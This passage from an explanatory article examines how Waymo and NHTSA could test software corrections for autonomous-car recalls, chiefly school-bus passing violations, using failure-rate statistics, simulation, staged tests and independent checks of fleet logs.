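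Of these five recalls, only the construction-zone recall includes a stated failure of recognition. In the school-bus and flood cases, the cars detected the hazard but responded incorrectly. In the closed-lane and hand-signal cases, the public does not know whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault. A car might fail to detect an officer's raised hand, or detect it but give more weight to a green light. NHTSA can require a recall in either case, but engineers need to know the cause to choose suitable tests for the remedy.

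### Testing a correction for a rare error

Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, Waymo's cars received 12 citations for passing school buses, or about one per 1.2 million miles at 2 million miles a week. A dozen recordings are very few for training a network, and engineers also need some for testing. If they train on eight and the new network handles the other four correctly, its failure rate could still be just over half, at 95 per cent confidence. They can stage more encounters on a track or vary the recordings in simulation, but the new examples will share whatever the engineers misunderstood about the originals.

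The correction can also make the car perform worse in other situations. A car trained to wait longer for school buses might wait behind a bus that has broken down, or block an ambulance. To find such effects, the company has to test many situations unrelated to the recall. Even then, rare errors can get through. If a release fails in 1 school-bus encounter in 1,000, it has an 82 per cent chance of passing a test of 200 randomly chosen encounters (0.999²⁰⁰).

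Simulation can supply thousands of encounters quickly, but once the corrected car stays still where the original drove on, the simulator has to generate what the bus driver, the children and the cars behind do next. In the school-bus case, the error depended on how the car interpreted other vehicles' intentions, so small mistakes in simulating those vehicles could hide it. A simulation that assumed remote staff answered correctly would also have missed the violation of 12 January. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its November correction but did not describe the tests. It began installing the correction six days after deciding to deploy it.

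If Waymo had spent three months testing the correction, its cars would have kept passing school buses unless it also took them off those streets. A reasonable approach is to install a promising correction quickly, restrict the cars where the hazard is most likely, and lift the restriction once there is good evidence that the correction works. Waymo did roughly this on freeways in June, but the incidents in October suggest that it lifted the restriction too early or that a later change undid some of the improvement.

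### What would prove a cure

A convincing demonstration would start with a fixed set of scenarios. For school buses, the set would include every known violation, with variations in lighting, direction of approach, stop-arm position and nearby vehicles. The company would keep these scenarios out of training, so that the network couldn't learn the answers, and run them on every later release. The tests would probably catch a return of the August error, but they would not establish how often the cars fail in traffic, because scenarios chosen for a test are not a representative sample of driving.

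The company or NHTSA would therefore also have to set an acceptable failure rate before seeing the results, and count enough real encounters to test it. The 3/λ rule applies to encounters as well as miles. Suppose the limit is one violation in 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, and the fleet has 2,000 such encounters in a school week.

| Violations observed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | School weeks |
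|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 24 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 32 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 encounters takes most of a school term, and any significant software change in that time weakens the evidence. The few runs in a track test, such as the competency tests NHTSA is planning, could not establish a rate this low. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters, a large improvement would be obvious much sooner, because the old software would be expected to produce about ten violations in five weeks. Five weeks without a violation would then be strong evidence that the update had helped.

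An average over all encounters can hide a dangerous case. Suppose the error occurs only when another priority vehicle is waiting behind the car, which happens in 1 encounter in 20. A record of 30,000 encounters without an error then includes 1,500 of these, which is only enough to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 500 of them. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for that case, the fleet would need 300 school weeks. The company would have to rely much more on staged and simulated encounters, and explain why they are realistic.

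Someone other than the company also needs to check the count. A car that does not recognise a stop arm may not record the encounter, so its log could omit the failures the remedy was meant to prevent. Austin's school buses have their own cameras, so an investigator could compare the district's recordings with Waymo's logs. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of school-bus encounters. With that number and the incident dates, the agency could calculate the failure rate before and after the update, but outsiders cannot while the totals remain confidential.
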